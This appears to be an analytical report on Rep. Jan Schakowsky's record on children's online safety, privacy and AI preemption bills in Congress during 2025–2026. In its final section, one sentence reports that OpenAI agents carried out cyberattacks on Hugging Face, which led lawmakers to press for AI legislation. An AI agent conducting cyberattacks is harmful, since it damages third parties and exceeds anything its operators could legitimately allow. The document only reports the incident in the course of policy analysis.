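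Ruane also told Pallone that most of the bills dealt with older kinds of services, and that broad preemption could keep states from responding quickly to generative AI. She cited press reports that Congress might pair the children's package with a separate provision overriding state AI laws, which would have revived much of what the Senate had rejected in July.

### The case for one national standard

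The sponsors' best argument was that many state laws were not protecting anyone. Committee staff wrote that more than a dozen states had passed broad children's online safety laws, and that courts had temporarily blocked the vast majority on First Amendment grounds. Guthrie said a law that gets struck down "protects no one". Bilirakis said he had changed KOSA to make it durable and asked members not to "mistake durability for weakness".

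Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association supported them on both points. He said courts would reject a vague duty of care and that differing state rules confused platforms and consumers. Joel Thayer, who heads the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, thought Congress could now learn from the states' experiments. He said a child in Texas should have the same protection as a child in California.

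The court rulings are a weak reason to preempt state laws, though they are a good reason to draft a law carefully. Judges can block unconstitutional state laws without Congress, so preemption matters most for laws that would survive in court, such as the Texas privacy rule. Ruane thought preemption might also affect families' product liability suits against technology companies. Thayer's point about equal treatment is stronger, because a national law would help children in states that have none. But a federal minimum standard would also help those children, without weakening protections for children in Texas.

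Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, complained that the panel included no parents. She called the House versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0 "a gift to the big tech companies" and "a slap in the face to the parents" and others who had worked on stronger bills. Bereaved families did not all have the same priorities. Berkman, who had Chapman's father and another bereaved parent sitting behind him, said KOSA's provisions would "materially move safety forward". He mainly asked for Sammy's Law, which would let families use outside software to get alerts about dangerous content on a child's account. The House left it out of the package it later passed.

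### March 5: "still weak"

The subcommittee marked up the bills on December 11, and the full committee took up the legislation on March 5, 2026. Republicans combined 12 bills, including KOSA and the two on chatbots, into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act.

Schakowsky's prepared statement this time was more than 300 words long, several times the length of her December statement. She thanked the bereaved parents in the room and wrote that kids had "literally died as a result of Big Tech's choices". She called the bills "still weak" and wrote that the parents had not come for "a watered-down response". She said she was looking forward to "the real bill" and urged her colleagues to oppose the current ones.

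She did not say what the real bill should contain. She blamed companies that "ignore foreseeable harms", conduct that a duty of care is meant to prevent, but she did not explicitly ask for such a duty. She also did not repeat her objection to blocking state laws or her call for a privacy law, and she again did not mention chatbots, although the KIDS Act would regulate them.

The committee approved the KIDS Act 28 to 24. No Democrat supported it, according to The Washington Times (2026), so Schakowsky almost certainly voted no.

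### June: a compromise, and her vote for it

Pallone and Guthrie kept negotiating and announced a deal on June 22. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), they added privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers. They also rewrote the preemption language to let states set stricter rules.

The new clause would override a state law only where it conflicts with the federal one. It would preserve state contract, tort and product liability law, along with any state rule that gives "greater protection to minors". The Congressional Research Service describes this as a federal floor. Texas could keep its rule on children's data, and any state could require chatbot companies to do more than provide hotline numbers and remind users to take a break.

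The compromise also dealt with companies that avoid finding out how old their users are. KOSA, COPPA 2.0 and the SAFE Bots Act would apply if a company "should have known" that a user was a minor. In December, Ruane had said the House's COPPA 2.0 would apply to most companies only if they had actual knowledge that a user was a minor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that services would protect themselves by checking everyone's age with identity documents or face scans.

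Pallone's own bill in December would have barred data brokers from collecting or using minors' data and let individuals sue them for damages. The compromise would only require brokers that sell such data to register with the FTC and pay a fee. The KIDS Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, and the duty of care was still missing.

The House passed the bill on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Republicans voted 162 to 32 in favor and Democrats 104 to 85, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026). Schakowsky voted yes, as did Castor and Mullin, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (2026).

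Her vote is easier to reconcile with her December statement than with her March one. In December she objected to blocking state laws while the country had no national privacy law. It still had none in June, but the bill no longer blocked stricter state laws. In March she asked for a much stronger bill. The new knowledge standard and privacy rules went some way toward that, but the companies' central obligation was still to have reasonable policies. The roll call does not record members' reasons, but the change on state law probably won her over.

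Senators Blackburn, Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opposed the House bill because it lacked the duty of care. Pallone answered that states could still impose one. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said the bill would shield social media companies from the lawsuits they increasingly face. The clause preserving tort and product liability law meets much of that objection, although a company might still cite its compliance with the federal rules as evidence that it acted reasonably. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, worried instead that the bill gave officials too much power over how websites work.

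The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA on August 5 (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*) and advanced three other bills the same day. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum 2026) describes a package that would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. AI companies would also have to build privacy safeguards for children and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. The House bill would give parents less control over chatbots, since the SAFE Bots Act relies mainly on disclosures and company policies. The committee's vote sent KOSA to the Senate floor, but the two chambers still had to agree on a single text, and they disagreed mainly about the duty of care.

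## 2026: a new privacy bill, state AI laws and competition with China

While Pallone and Guthrie were still negotiating over the KIDS Act, the committee's Republicans returned to a national privacy law. On June 3, 2026, the subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce of Pennsylvania had introduced in April. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero of the privacy association IAPP trace the bill to a working group that Guthrie set up in February 2025. Joyce said the group's task included finding a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans". All of the bill's original sponsors were Republicans.

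In her prepared statement, Schakowsky complained that Democrats "were not included" this time. She called the bill "extremist" and wrote that it put corporations over consumers, blocked stronger state privacy laws and prevented consumers from suing Big Tech.

She said much less of this aloud, according to the transcript by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*. She called the exclusion of Democrats "very distressing to me" and broke off. An aide prompted her with "Corporations over consumers", and she said that corporations "cannot be over consumers right now". She yielded to Mullin, who made the argument about state laws. Neither mentioned lawsuits.

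### Corporations and consumers

The bill would let people see, correct, delete and copy the data a company holds on them, and refuse targeted advertising and the sale of their data. Companies would need consent before processing sensitive data such as health information.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary for each purpose "as disclosed to the consumer". This data minimization rule is weaker than the one in the ADPPA, which mainly allowed companies to use data for a service the person had requested. Under the new rule, a supermarket with a loyalty program could list personalized pricing in its privacy notice and use a shopper's purchases to estimate the most she would pay for eggs. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center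 (EPIC), a privacy group, gave much the same example at the hearing.

Schakowsky asked Fitzgerald how the bill would benefit corporations "rather than the American people". Fitzgerald said the bill copied state laws that began as a draft by large technology companies in Washington State, and contained about five pages of exemptions. Guthrie replied that this "absolutely was not the process" behind the federal bill. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said her state's legislature had unanimously passed a very similar law, which a Democratic governor signed. Her account shows support for such laws beyond the technology industry, but does not rebut Fitzgerald's criticism of the minimization rule.

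Tyler Bridegan, who had led privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general, gave a better defense. He said the company would have to prove that a person's consent was specific and informed, and that Texas had more than once recovered over a billion dollars under laws based on consent. He pointed out that California lets companies use sensitive data after merely giving notice. For sensitive data, the bill would be stricter than California's law, so Schakowsky's first objection is too broad, though it is fair for ordinary data such as shopping records.

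### State laws and the right to sue

She was right that the bill would block stronger state laws. It would stop states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", wording that Ruane had criticized in the children's bills. The clause contains no exceptions. The ADPPA had exempted the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act by name, but the new bill also regulates biometric data and would probably stop Illinois from enforcing that law.

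Under the federal bill, California would lose its Delete Act, which lets residents ask every registered data broker to delete their data with a single request. Fitzgerald said about 300,000 Californians had used it in five months. Residents would instead have to contact each broker separately while the government took up to three years to study a universal opt-out.

Obernolte challenged Fitzgerald's view that the bill would be worse than no federal law. Most states have no comprehensive privacy law, he said, so their residents would gain rights. Fitzgerald answered that most companies already let people nationwide access, correct and delete their data because so many states require it. That reduces the bill's benefit but doesn't eliminate it, because companies can withdraw what they offer voluntarily.

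Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that companies face "50 moving goalposts". She also said that 21 of the 22 state laws share the same core structure. If so, complying should be easier than the number of laws suggests, although she counted at least 30 amendments that companies have had to follow.

Schakowsky's objection about lawsuits is mostly right too. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, and they would first have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation. If the company fixed it and promised not to repeat it, they could not sue. Bridegan thought this would excuse little serious misconduct, because a company that has collected data without consent cannot undo that.

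The bill would also take away existing rights to sue. It would repeal the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which lets people sue companies that disclose what they watch, and would probably end suits under the Illinois biometric law. But "prevents consumers from suing Big Tech" overstates the bill's effect if it means every kind of suit, since consumers could still bring antitrust cases, for example. The effect on suits over addictive design is less certain. Fitzgerald cited a $27 million settlement between social media companies and a Kentucky school district and said there was no way of knowing whether similar cases could go forward.

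Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, defended leaving out a private right of action. He said law firms had filed more than 4,600 suits claiming that cookies and other ordinary website tools amount to wiretapping, some of them against roofers and plumbers. Watts said small businesses settle for $10,000 or $15,000 because fighting the suits costs more.

These are good reasons to limit lawsuits, but Congress could let people sue under the bill without exposing most small businesses, which the bill already excludes. It generally covers companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue and data on more than 200,000 people, as well as some smaller firms that make much of their money selling data. Fitzgerald also noted that the ADPPA had focused on court orders and compensation for actual damages, which would give lawyers less reason to file weak cases.

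### What the bill provides on automated decisions

In 2024 Schakowsky praised a right to opt out of algorithmic decisions about housing, jobs or healthcare. The SECURE Data Act has a narrower version. A company that relies on profiling to deny someone a healthcare service, a rental or a job opportunity would have to disclose the profiling beforehand and let the person opt out.

The right to opt out applies only to decisions made with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention". If a large landlord's software rejected a thousand applicants and an employee approved the list without reading it, the landlord could argue that a human was involved and that the applicants therefore had no right to opt out. The April 2024 draft of APRA would have covered software that merely helped a person decide.

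The exemptions remove much of what is left of the right. The definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context, and the bill also exempts data on job applicants, so the right may be almost useless to job seekers. Most hospitals and health insurers are exempt because federal health privacy rules already apply to them. Landlords often rely on reports from tenant-screening companies, and the bill exempts data in those reports that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. That law lets tenants dispute errors in a report but not refuse an automated decision.

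The bill also forbids companies to process data in ways that federal anti-discrimination laws already prohibit. The FTC could not enforce this clause and would have to pass complaints to another agency. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked who would enforce it, and Fitzgerald said that was unclear. State attorneys general apparently could enforce it, since the bill withholds that power only from the FTC.

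Schakowsky did not raise automated decisions at the hearing, but two of her colleagues discussed AI. Clarke said the bill had weakened the definition of consequential decisions and would override state civil rights laws. Trahan said anyone with an AI model could combine data bought from brokers to infer a person's income, sexual orientation or place of worship. As of late August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee.

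### Preemption after the moratorium

The privacy bill could also override some state AI laws. A state law on tenant-scoring software, for example, would probably "relate to" the bill's provisions on automated decisions. Meanwhile, the White House and Obernolte were trying to preempt state AI laws directly.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, including broadband money, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. Unlike an act of Congress, the order could not itself override a state law. A state could keep enforcing its law unless a court stopped it, but might lose federal money, much as under Cruz's Senate version of the moratorium.

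Trump also asked two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to recommend a national standard that would preempt state AI laws. Kratsios told a House hearing that the order made exceptions for state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said she believed the order was unconstitutional and that Congress should not block state protections without passing its own.

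The White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence in March 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC* that the White House wanted Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, and to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". That would have left little room for a dedicated regulator to make up for whatever authority states lost.

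On June 4, the day after the privacy hearing, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws for three years but also create federal rules. Schakowsky had yielded her time to Trahan at the May 2025 hearing on the moratorium.

Developers of the most advanced models would have to publish how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and hire independent organizations to audit whether they follow their plans. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that the draft would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to help run the system. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the audits would take place twice a year and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Comparable state laws cap total fines at $1 million to $3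 million. Models would not need government approval before release.

The preemption would cover only state laws on the development of AI models, and apparently not laws on their use. Illinois could probably still regulate how employers use hiring software, for example. But its legislature had just passed a bill requiring outside audits of advanced models, which would probably be preempted. In that case, Illinois could not enforce its audit rules for three years, though federal audits would take their place. A state rule requiring a company to train its chatbot not to encourage suicide would be harder to classify, because it concerns both development and use.

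In *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, rejected the draft as it stood, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Jason Oxman, the trade-group leader who had testified at the subcommittee's manufacturing hearing, praised the draft's support for AI research and standards.

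Schakowsky was not among the six members who released the draft, and her prepared statements from that month do not mention it, so her position is unclear. Her main written objection to the moratorium was that it took away state protections and offered nothing in return. That objection would not fully apply to the draft, which included federal protections, but these concerned catastrophic risks, while her statements had mostly been about scams, privacy and children. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the draft did not address discrimination by AI models and had no child safety rules, which other bills before the committee covered.

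### Semiconductors and research

Republicans often argued that the United States needed lighter regulation to compete with China. At the June 3 hearing, Guthrie said, "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate." Schakowsky's statements on competition were about public investment instead.

In a written statement for an April 15 hearing on computer chips, Schakowsky defended the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories in the United States. She wrote that the country had let production move overseas "for too long", and that the act had created hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and strengthened national security. She gave no source for the jobs figure. She also wrote that President Trump had put this progress at risk, but did not say which of his actions she meant.

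She also wanted the government's chip policy to help ordinary families and not only enrich big companies. The CHIPS Act pays large chipmakers to build factories, so she cannot be objecting to corporate subsidies in themselves. She presumably wanted the public to get jobs and a secure supply of chips in return, but her statement is only a few sentences long and includes no conditions for companies that receive the money.

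On June 30, the day after the House passed the KIDS Act, the subcommittee met to consider ten bills presented as proposals "to Secure U.S. Technology Leadership". House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"* (2026) lists an Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a National Commission on Robotics Act and an American Quantum Competitiveness Act. Other bills dealt with memory chips, biomanufacturing, biosecurity, immersive technology and cars. The witnesses included the chief legal officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the chief science officer of the Federation of American Scientists.

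Schakowsky wrote that she was "shocked that we are having this hearing!" She argued that the country could not compete with China while the administration cut research funding and drove away top researchers. She wanted to invest in education and attract the best scientists and engineers to the United States. She then yielded to Castor.

Her argument is plausible, since AI and chip companies need trained researchers whatever Congress does about regulation. But she did not discuss any of the ten bills, and the subcommittee does not set research budgets. Congress had also resisted some of the cuts. Roll Call reported that the president's 2026 budget request would have cut $325 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing center, and that a compromise spending bill before the Senate rejected that cut.

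### July to December

The subcommittee turned to consumer protection on July 22. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Hearing on Legislation* lists twelve bills on subjects including scams, app stores, debt settlement and software that buys up event tickets. Guthrie and Bilirakis said the hearing would examine legislation that "empowers consumers" and "combats unfair and deceptive practices". None of the bills was a general AI law, but one would create a task force on scams, the danger Schakowsky had stressed when she opposed the moratorium.

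Eight days later, she, Clarke and Rob Menendez of New Jersey reintroduced a bill to let the FTC return money to defrauded consumers (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority*, 2026). The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the provision the agency had long used for this did not allow it. The bill would help victims of AI scams and other frauds if the FTC could find the scammer and recover the money.

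In July, Trahan and Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to disclose risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer of Virginia led ten members in urging House leaders to act on AI legislation after OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schakowsky was not one of the ten, but neither were most House members, so her absence is not evidence that she disagreed.

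The ten wrote that House committees had approved dozens of bipartisan bills, and they asked leaders to advance AI legislation urgently. On the same day, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not act quickly. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed will expire in early January 2027, when Schakowsky's last term ends.
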